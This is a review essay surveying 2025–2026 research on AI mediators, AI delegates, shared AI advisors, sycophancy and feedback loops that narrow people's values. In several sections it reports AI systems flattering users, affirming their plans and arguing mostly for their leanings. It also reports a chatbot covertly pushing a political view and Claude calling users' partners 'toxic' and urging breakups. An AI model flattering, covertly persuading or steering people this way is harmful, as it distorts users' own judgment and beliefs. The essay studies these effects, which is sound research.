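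*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations and more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The lead was modest, but the machine needed only seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

Groups were also less divided afterwards. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) note in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* that people who saw one another's opinions without a mediator did not converge in the same way, so learning where the others stood was not the only reason. The statement may have persuaded people by bringing their reasons together, or they may have moved towards it because it was well written and presented as the group's view. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, but people don't always notice when they conform.

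### Whose views get into the statement?

In the first statements, the majority and the minority each influenced the text roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the minority had more than its proportional share of influence. One likely reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to say about it.

The voting rule does not guarantee this result. Suppose four people want to lower the voting age and one does not. The system predicts how much each person would agree with each of three drafts, on a scale from 0 to 10.

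| | Each supporter | The opponent | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age to 16 | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Lower it for local elections, then review the effects | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Give young people a say in decisions that affect them | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Under ranked voting, the first draft beats each of the others by four votes to one. The second has the highest average. The third wins if the system considers only the least satisfied person, but it commits the group to almost nothing. An earlier version of the machine used rules like the last two. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings because strength of feeling is hard to compare between people, and people could exaggerate theirs to gain influence.

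Under ranked voting, then, the opponent has little protection unless the supporters like drafts that accommodate her or the drafting model writes few that don't. She also depends on the second model to predict her rankings correctly. People who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words may need a mediator most, but Tessler and colleagues warn that such models may be less accurate for them.

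In larger groups, a system that looks for the statement most people will endorse may also end up with something short and bland. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more stages. People could check the result at every stage. But if 100 of the 1,000 share an unpopular view and are spread evenly, each table has only one of them, whereas seated together they would fill ten tables. If every table's statement omits their view, the later stages won't bring it back.

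### Should a mediator aim for agreement?

Zaghouani describes an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because deliberation requires people to be free to challenge how others represent them. Volpe adds that in Habermas's theory, people need some agreement before they can have the right kind of discussion, but Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus.

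Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer. By "common ground" they mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement of common ground could therefore describe where the group agrees and disagrees, to prepare for a vote or a negotiation. They also want people to treat the machine's statements as proposals they can criticise and reject. But the system they tested chose statements for their predicted popularity, so one that described a disagreement could win only if enough people ranked it highly. Volpe's objection therefore seems strong if the statement ends the discussion, but much weaker if people go on to discuss it.

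Other systems display disagreement instead of looking for a single text. On Polis, an online platform, people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements unite the groups and which divide them. A minority whose members consistently vote alike appears as its own group. However, Tessler and colleagues point out that votes on separate statements may not capture the reasoning behind them.

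*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed by Fish and colleagues, for choosing several statements that together represent people's opinions in proportion to their numbers. Roughly, if five statements are to represent 100 people, any 20 who would strongly support the same statement have a claim to one of the five. This protects sizeable minorities better than choosing a single statement does, but ten people with an unusual view would have no such claim.

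Zaghouani proposes keeping the single statement but requiring it to include at least one minority critique and name any unresolved conflict of values. A measure called erasure would penalise the system for leaving out important critiques. For each critique, software would find the most similar clause in the statement, score the similarity, and subtract it from 1. A critique whose closest match scored 0.3 would add 0.7 to the penalty, before any weighting for importance. Nobody has yet shown that this works. One weakness is that a sentence can be worded much like a critique and still contradict it, since "we should lower the voting age" differs by one word from its opposite. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresented them, which seems a safer check.

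### Questions before the discussion

AI can also help people prepare to talk to one another. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read a short briefing on one policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public, and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on one of three tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone rated the policy again, discussed it by text with two people who had done the same task, and gave a final rating.

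The AI model behind the chatbot also scored the quality of the discussions, and checks against a second model and human raters supported its scores. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group, and the benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Written reflection did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did, perhaps because people who think alone tend to go over the arguments for their own side.

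Yet the groups that had used the chatbot also converged most.

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating during the task | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change in a person's rating from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Fall in the distance between a group's extremes during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prepared people to build a deeper consensus. But the differences are small, and their significance tests for these falls show only that each kind of group converged, without showing that some converged more than others. Some of the convergence may not have come from discussion, since people in earlier control groups drew closer together just by answering a survey twice.

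The last row also measures convergence only from the second rating, so it can count a return to the first rating as convergence. Suppose three people start at 2, 4 and 6, and the chatbot's questions lead the third to move to 7. If she returns to 6 during the discussion, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings falls by one point, but the group is back where it began. This could explain part of the result, because the chatbot changed more people's ratings before the discussion than the other tasks did.

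The rest could be learning or narrowing. People who had used the chatbot changed their ratings less during the discussion than those who had watched the video, by an average of 0.55 points compared with 0.70. Their groups still converged more, so their changes must have brought them closer together more often. They may have understood one another's reasons better or been readier to accommodate one another. We can't tell which from the quality score, because a group can raise it by trying harder to build consensus, as well as by justifying its views well and respecting counterarguments.

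Some evidence counts against the more worrying interpretation. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions, so the chatbot probably did not steer people towards its own view. Converging more also does not seem to have made chatbot users worse at understanding the other side. After the discussion, they rated their own understanding about as highly as everyone else did, though self-ratings may be inaccurate.

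### When an AI system takes the dissenter's side

Preparation may not help a dissenter who has too much to lose by annoying the majority. Lee, Hwang and colleagues studied this problem in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors", whose instructions favoured safe choices, and one "junior", whose instructions favoured bold ones. The juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group made two decisions by text chat, such as whom to promote. It made one without AI and the other with one of two AI systems.

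The first system posted counterarguments to the majority's view every eight messages. The second did the same and also let the junior send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about the private channel. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
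| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments made the juniors feel less isolated, but the relay, meant to protect them, made matters worse. The seniors often disregarded what the system posted. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. The juniors could therefore watch the group dismiss their arguments without being able to defend them as their own. They also had to decide what to say openly and what to send privately, then wait for the system's next turn. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) concludes that anonymity can protect people from retaliation while depriving them of credit and the sense of being heard.

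Anonymity seems to do less harm in the Habermas Machine. One reason may be that the machine restates the majority's views too, so nobody can discount only the minority's. Another may be that participants have no power over one another's pay.

About 80% of the final decisions followed the seniors' preferences. The counterarguments made dissent more comfortable but not much more influential. Only 12 juniors used each system, and they were defending a position the researchers had assigned them. People with sincere objections might care less about feeling comfortable and more about changing the decision. As with human devil's advocates, a majority may find it easy to hear out an opponent when it knows the opponent is only playing a part.

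### Staying in the same room

A minority view can also disappear from a group because the people who hold it leave. To study whether AI writing help affects this, Huq and colleagues ran 80 online sessions with 711 Americans. Participants discussed a political controversy in groups of three or four. Each session had four three-minute rounds, and participants could change groups after each round. In some sessions, an AI model suggested messages that firmly expressed the user's view. In others, its suggestions also acknowledged the other members' points and looked for common ground. In a third set of sessions, people wrote without help.

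The researchers measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. It is 1 if everyone talks only to people who share their opinion, and close to 0 if groups form at random. The correlation fell by 0.135 over the session with suggestions that considered others, and stayed level or rose slightly without help. Suggestions based only on the user's view made no significant difference to the correlation, but the groups' average opinions moved apart faster than they did without help.

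Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their opinion, so the groups became more mixed because people chose to group with different people. Diversity rose within groups without falling across the population, which is rare among the experiments on discussion. Huq and colleagues attribute this result to friendlier conversation. When people wrote without help, their messages tended to be less positive the more they differed from the rest of the group, but suggestions designed to take others into account weakened this tendency.

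In a separate, later experiment, the researchers only told people to acknowledge others' points and look for common ground. This had no detectable effect on segregation, so the ready-made wording seems to have mattered. But that wording also makes it unclear how much the groups gained, because AI wrote 37% of the messages in the sessions where its suggestions considered others, and participants rarely edited them. A model that always suggests common ground may keep an objector in the discussion while softening her objection.

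### How AI models deliberate with one another

AI delegates would take part in discussions themselves, so how they debate matters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had three models judge who was at fault in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them. In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. In the other, they took turns, so the second model saw the first's verdict before giving its own.

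| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its first verdict when models answered at the same time | 0.6–3.1% | 28.2–34.1% | 33.3–41.2% |
| Odds of giving a verdict if it gave the same one in the last round | 8.3 times higher | 4.5 times higher | 2.8 times higher |
| Odds of giving a verdict if another model has just given it in the same round | 8.7 times higher | 1.05 times higher | 5.2 times higher |

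GPT-4.1 therefore tended to keep a verdict it had already given, but to adopt another model's verdict if it saw that one first. It and Claude agreed in the first round on 66% of the dilemmas when they answered separately, nearly 90% when they took turns and Claude went first, and only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. When all three models took turns, they reached consensus on almost every dilemma, although people had found these dilemmas especially divisive.

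A person's AI delegate could thus support or oppose a view depending on when it spoke. As with human groups, the obvious remedy is to collect every delegate's answer before any delegate sees the others'. Telling the models to give more weight to consensus was less effective. They changed their verdicts more often, but agreement rose by only one to three percentage points in two of the three pairings, partly because models sometimes swapped positions.

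The values the models cited also converged. When a debate began in disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% when they failed to agree. A model might adopt its opponent's values because they are persuasive, or it might change its verdict first and then adopt the opponent's reasons for it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen acknowledge that newer models had already overtaken the three they tested, so the habits of those three may not carry over to newer models. The finding that turn order matters is a more general warning, but researchers need to retest it on current models.

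Keshmirian found that groups of models, like groups of people, shift towards utilitarian answers. If delegates also shift this way, they could together approve something that most of the people they represent would reject. Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite the finding as evidence that models reason differently in groups than they do alone, and differently from people deliberating together. Their own experiment did not test for a utilitarian shift, because they asked who was to blame, not whether to break a moral rule for a greater benefit.

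The models in these debates were not representing particular people. Giving models different characters adds less variety of opinion when they discuss a question together than when they answer separately. In Yao's *More Is Not More* (2026), seven models answered 100 open-ended questions, with and without detailed descriptions of the people they were meant to be. The descriptions increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when each simulated person gave a single answer, by 82% when each also responded to two follow-up questions, and by only 15% when five of them discussed the question together.

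The group discussions did produce a wider spread of opinions than single answers, including many that the follow-up questions never brought out. But much of the variety that came from the characters disappeared once they could read one another's contributions. Instructions to disagree did not widen the spread of opinions in the group discussions. Yao got more variety by combining the results of several methods than from any one of them.

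### Delegates for absent people

Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, uses AI delegates to represent real people. A delegate interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's values, and then joins discussions on its own, often without the user knowing at the time. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the statements that other delegates propose. The site combines the rankings using the same voting method as the Habermas Machine and publishes a single winning statement. When Low and colleagues analysed the site, 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

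The delegates tended to write similar opinions. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each discussion, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 delegates began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Delegates with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may have more unusual views. Still, the result suggests that a delegate with no specific instructions gives the model's default opinion, so fifty people could appear to agree on a question they have never considered.

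Choosing a single winning statement narrows the range of views further. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one, using two AI models to rate how well each statement represented the delegates and how specific it was. The site's own method scored highest for representation, but its statements were vague, scoring only about 2 out of 5 for specificity. An instruction to be concrete raised specificity to between 3 and 4. One model rated the concrete statement as more representative than a standard summary in 26% of its clear verdicts, and the other did so in 87%, so it is hard to say how much representation a group must give up to get a statement it could act on.

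Users can correct anything their delegate writes, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions to review. But only 8 of the 91 people whose delegates ran on the site's own software had ever revised an opinion. Low and colleagues also point out that correcting the delegate's notes changes only what it writes later. Its earlier contributions stay the same unless the user finds and changes each one.

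Of the few corrections that users made, some softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing AI as "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others added a consideration that the delegate had left out. Low and colleagues encouraged such mistakes by instructing delegates to state one clear position, without hedging or presenting both sides, in order to avoid bland summaries. Delegates may admit that they don't know what their user thinks, but they have no good way to represent someone who finds both sides persuasive. Her doubts might be what the group most needs to hear, but they will be missing from the discussion unless she reads what her delegate wrote and adds them.

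## Do people who consult the same AI advisors come to think alike?

AI mediators and delegates are still mostly experiments, but many people already ask AI systems for advice individually. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026. A shared AI advisor is one AI model, or a few similar ones, that many people consult separately. Most of these people will never meet, so they can't pressure one another, but they might still come to think alike because they all consult the same source.

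Shared AI advisors narrow a population's values only if they give similar answers, people move towards those answers, and the population becomes less diverse as a result. Each can happen without the next. People may ignore the advice, or many may change their minds in different directions.

### How similar are the models' answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a page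 about success, wealth and self-help, two models produced the same nine words, though both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

These scores look high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for answers to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format. When they compared answers that gave different ideas to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some of it remains unexplained.

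The original study's best-known example was also wrong in its details. Jiang and colleagues reported that when models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label 2,150 answers that the original researchers had shared. About 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 81% mentioned a river, and the rest included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. There was no second large cluster, but the answers were at least as concentrated as the original description suggested. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

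Nobody knows whether human writers would choose more varied metaphors for time than AI models do. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of human writers might choose that metaphor nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers they received.

They also found that rewording a request can make the answers more varied. When they told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and many more answers could not be classified. Rewording is also more useful for poets than for people who want advice, because someone who asks whether to leave a job is unlikely to ask for an unexpected answer.

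Models might favour common answers for several reasons. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) reviews evidence that training data leaves out some groups' experiences and that models exaggerate whatever is most common in the data. Later training to make models helpful and safe tends to reduce variety further.

### Which values do models favour?

Similarity scores are a poor guide to values, because two answers about whether to have children can share most of their words and reach opposite conclusions. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked at models' choices instead. The researchers took 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and advice from men or women. In one, someone had to decide whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. An AI model named the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment or stability,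 and the researchers grouped these values into four broad kinds. Three models then chose between the options, and in every forum all three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

This is better evidence of a shared outlook than a shared metaphor is, but the models had to pick an option without asking questions or explaining themselves, and they may behave differently when advising someone in conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide £97 between a person and a malaria charity. It gave everything to the charity all 20 times. When it advised real people on the same decision, it suggested donating about £37 on average, while human advisors suggested about £36.

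The model seems to have adapted its advice to the people it was talking to. Models can therefore share the same values when researchers test them alone but still give different people different advice. The reason may be sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or validate what they already seem to think. People usually consider sycophancy a fault, and many researchers fear it drives people to extremes, but it could also stop a shared advisor from giving everyone the same answer.

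### A flattering advisor that brings people together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how sycophantic advice affects people's choices. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money, or how much tax someone owes. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

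The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together than if they had decided alone.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

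The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged, so sycophancy worked against convergence but did not push people further apart than they would have been without advice.

Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted the opposite, that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap. The survey had first asked them whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have encouraged that prediction. Part of the measured convergence may be an artefact of three decisions that offered only two options, where almost any change of mind brings people together. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured how certain people were about those three decisions instead of what they chose, the overall reduction fell to 0.13 standard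 deviations.

The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. It grew noticeably only when people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. The results for moral tasks did not clearly differ from the others, but the moral tasks were mostly about sharing money, cooperating or paying for a public benefit. None was as closely tied to people's identities as abortion or religion, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might do more harm on questions like these.

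### How can people learn from a flatterer?

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people useful information and that people corrected for its flattery. Suppose two people are choosing a number from 0 to 100, and one leans towards 70 and the other towards 30. The chatbot has information that points to 50, but it shifts its advice 10 points towards each person's leaning, so it recommends 60 to one and 40 to the other. Each person then moves halfway from their own number to the number they think the chatbot's information points to.

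| | Person who leans high | Person who leans low | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| They know about the 10 points and subtract them | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| They take the advice at face value | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| The chatbot shifts its advice by 20 points, but they subtract only 10 | 65 | 35 | 30 |

Extra flattery from a chatbot matters only when people don't expect it. If they know how much it flatters them, they can work out what it would have said otherwise. This fits the finding that people converged less when they used the more sycophantic chatbot. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, since the frequent users may have learned how much flattery to expect.

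In the example, however, people who take the advice at face value also move closer together, so convergence alone doesn't show that people discount flattery. The two kinds of user may also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not observe anyone discounting flattery.

There is better evidence that information contributed. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Choices also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments, but not in longer conversations or ones where it asked more questions. The findings on convergence are only correlations, but they suggest people were responding to what the chatbot told them, not just using the time to think.

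### Why convergence is not yet a loss of values

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between the averages of two groups, which can shrink even as the population as a whole becomes more varied. Suppose two people who lean low both choose 3, and two who lean high both choose 7. After taking advice, the first two choose 1 and 6, and the others choose 4 and 9. The gap between the averages falls from 4 to 3, but the variance across all four people rises from 5.3 to 11.3. Nothing suggests this happened in the experiment, but we can't rule it out from the gap alone.

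Choices can also converge without any change in values, for example when a chatbot corrects two people's different mistakes about a tax bill. The experiment measured choices only a few minutes after the advice, so people might have gone back to their old habits the next day.

Even useful advice can make a population more vulnerable to a shared mistake. If a million people ask the same model, its errors won't cancel out the way independent guessers' errors can.

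The range of reasons people consider would be a more direct measure of narrowing. A pilot study, *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), asked 29 people to think through ethical decisions. Those who had to use AI considered more perspectives than those who could not, though their counterarguments were not clearly more varied. Each group had only nine or ten people, so this is weak evidence. The study also leaves open whether AI suggested the same extra perspectives to everyone. Shared suggestions would be harmless if people added them to their own perspectives, but they would narrow the population's values if people stopped mentioning considerations that only they had thought of.

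### Do people follow AI advice on moral questions?

People may follow an AI system's moral judgments if it gives reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Asch's conformity experiment to trolley-type dilemmas, with 165 participants. Some heard six confederates agree on an answer that most people reject. Others heard the same answer from what they believed was an AI system, with either no explanation or a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The researchers were actually playing recordings. The supposed AI system influenced people about as much as the six confederates when it gave reasons, and much less when it didn't.

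The kind of influence seems to have differed too. Among people who heard the confederates, 56% of the answers given aloud differed from those written privately, compared with under 3% among people who heard the AI system's reasons. Many people apparently went along with the confederates only in public, while those who followed the AI system mostly gave the same answers in private. But the confederates gave no reasons, so the reasoning rather than the source may explain the difference. A fairer comparison would have people and AI systems give the same arguments.

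AI advice made little difference in an experiment by Maier and colleagues in which people had real money at stake. Participants decided how they would divide £97 between themselves and a charity if they won it in a lottery. Before deciding, they talked to ChatGPT-5.5, talked to another person, or got no advice. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donated about the same amount.

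| | AI advice | Human advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

These differences were not statistically significant, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Talking to the same model also does not seem to have changed how much people's donations varied, which the averages alone could not show. The three groups were of similar size and had nearly the same margins of error, so donations were about as varied among people who had talked to the same model as among people who had talked to nobody.

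One reason may be that the chatbot seldom gave people a reason to change. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations and never openly challenged a plan, while human advisors affirmed the plan in 47%. In the moral dilemmas, by contrast, the supposed AI system gave its answer regardless of what the participant thought.

### Persuasion in everyday use

Researchers have known for several years that AI systems can shift political opinions. In an experiment published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues had people write about social media with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. Experiments like this show what happens when researchers have people use AI on a chosen topic, but not how often it happens outside experiments.

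In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 American voters who used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36, about ten times as much. On the question of whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the open conversation.

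Covert persuasion had little effect partly because basic income often didn't come up. About 40% of people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its average effect on everyone else was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than an argument on the subject.

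Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their results support this in the case of a company secretly promoting one policy, but are less reassuring about broader values. A chatbot would rarely have a natural reason to mention basic income, whereas a preference for growth over connection could affect its advice about jobs, friends and family without anyone intending it. In another part of the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. When the chatbot presented social media more positively, people's opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later.

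Some people ask AI systems for moral verdicts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that people were handing over moral judgments to it. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In these, people asked questions such as "am I wrong" or whether a partner's behaviour was manipulative. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told people to leave them. Users seemed to accept the answers and rarely pushed back.

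The researchers found no confirmed case in which someone had adopted a value judgment that went against their own values. But they could count a case only if the person recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who had fully adopted the chatbot's judgment and had no reason to complain. They did find people who regretted sending messages the chatbot had written, one of whom said "it wasn't me".

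Verdicts of this kind need not make people agree. If two quarrelling partners each describe the quarrel to a sycophantic chatbot, it may tell each that the other is toxic. They would then disagree more strongly, but in the same terms, and might stop asking whether either of them had merely been tired or unkind. A survey of opinions could miss such a loss of values, though nobody has yet shown that it happens.

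Users also seem to like some of this advice, since they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may want more reassurance about a relationship than about an investment, and those who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found that all were sycophantic, but sycophancy had not clearly increased since 2024.

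None of these studies shows whether sharing an advisor makes a population's values less diverse. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to use one shared model, a variety of models, or no model for several months, then compare how much choices and reasons vary within each group. If sharing itself has an effect, people with the same model should become more alike than people with different ones.

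### Would several advisors help?

People could consult several models to avoid relying on one source. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI advisors that were each right 70% of the time. Three advisors made people more accurate than one, but five were no better than three. People relied too heavily on advisors who all agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, as in Asch's experiment, but wide disagreement confused people.

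The researchers chose advisors that made different mistakes, but popular models may make the same ones. Three independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong in 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), while three copies of one advisor will all be wrong in 30%. Someone who consults three very similar models may therefore trust their agreement too much. On questions of value, a useful panel would have to include models with different priorities, such as one that gives more weight to connection and another that gives more to growth. The person would then have to spend time comparing them and could still choose whichever agreed with her.

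### Would a personal advisor help?

A company could instead give each person an advisor that knows their values. This would stop a single model's preferences from spreading to everyone, but people might keep their differing views because they never learn anything from outside them. The more sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was a crude version of such an advisor. It preserved the gap between people with opposite leanings, but it stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often than the ordinary chatbot.

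An advisor's effect on a person depends on whether it matches the decision her values favour, her reasons for it, or both. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study with all three kinds of advisor, built from each participant's own values. An advisor that matches only the decision may please a person without helping her understand why she wants that decision. One that starts from her reasons but reaches a different decision might show her a conflict among her values. She would need to be able to correct its picture of her, though, because her values may have changed since it was made.

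A third approach is to show people what the model would usually say, so that they can choose something else. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a writing tool that generates twelve answers to a request, maps where they cluster, and lets the user steer away from the cluster with a slider. The tool produced much more varied text, and most of the 16 people who tried it were willing to use its strongest setting for several kinds of task. But the further the text moved from the cluster, the less relevant it was to the request.

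An advisor could do something similar with values by telling a user that most of its answers would favour taking the new job, then setting out what someone who put friendship first would say. This would take longer to read, and people in a hurry might skip it. Unusual advice is also riskier than an unusual metaphor from the writing tool, which does little harm if it fails. Advice isn't better for being unusual, and the common answer to a moral question may be common because it is right.

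## Can people and AI systems lock each other into a narrow set of values?

An AI advisor and the people who consult it influence each other. Developers train models on what people write and which answers they prefer, so a new version may learn opinions that an earlier version helped to form. If it does, people who treat the new version's agreement as independent support are counting their own evidence twice.

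Suppose someone has one piece of evidence that puts the odds of a claim being true at 2 to 1. A model trained on her writing also gives odds of 2 to 1. She treats this as new evidence and moves to 4 to 1. The next version is trained on her new view and gives 4 to 1, which she combines with her original evidence to reach 8 to 1, though she still has only one piece of evidence. People who have all read the same newspaper article can make a similar mistake when they compare opinions, but here the mistake can grow with every version of the model.

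In a related problem called model collapse, models trained on AI-generated text gradually lose information about the original data. Developers can limit this by keeping older data or filtering out AI-written text. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that filtering can't restore the independence of people's behaviour. Even text that a person wrote entirely herself may reflect thinking that a model has shaped.

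### When does the loop lock in an error?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe the loop mathematically. Many people try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and in each round everyone takes a new private measurement with some random error. Each person has a private belief, which is the average of her own measurements, and a combined belief, which also takes account of the AI's reports. The AI sees only the combined beliefs, merges them and reports the result to everyone. People don't talk to one another.

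Each belief comes with a degree of confidence, and more confident beliefs count for more. A matrix of trust weights sets how far each party discounts the confidence of each other party. At a weight of 1, it takes the other's confidence at face value, and at 0.1 it counts only a tenth of it. Suppose there are N − 1 users and one AI, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. When the users report their confidence to the AI, it comes back to each of them multiplied by

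(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

The number of users matters because the AI adds their confidence together. If the product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and the combined beliefs approach the truth as people take more measurements. If it is above 1, the echoes grow until they outweigh new evidence.

| 100 users and one AI | Both weights 0.08 | Both weights 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.64 | 1.44 |
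| Size of an echo after ten round trips, compared with the original | 0.01 | 38 |
| Combined beliefs | Approach the truth | Settle on an error, with growing confidence |

When both weights are 0.12, the measurements from the first ten rounds keep about 84% of the influence on people's beliefs, no matter how many more measurements people take.

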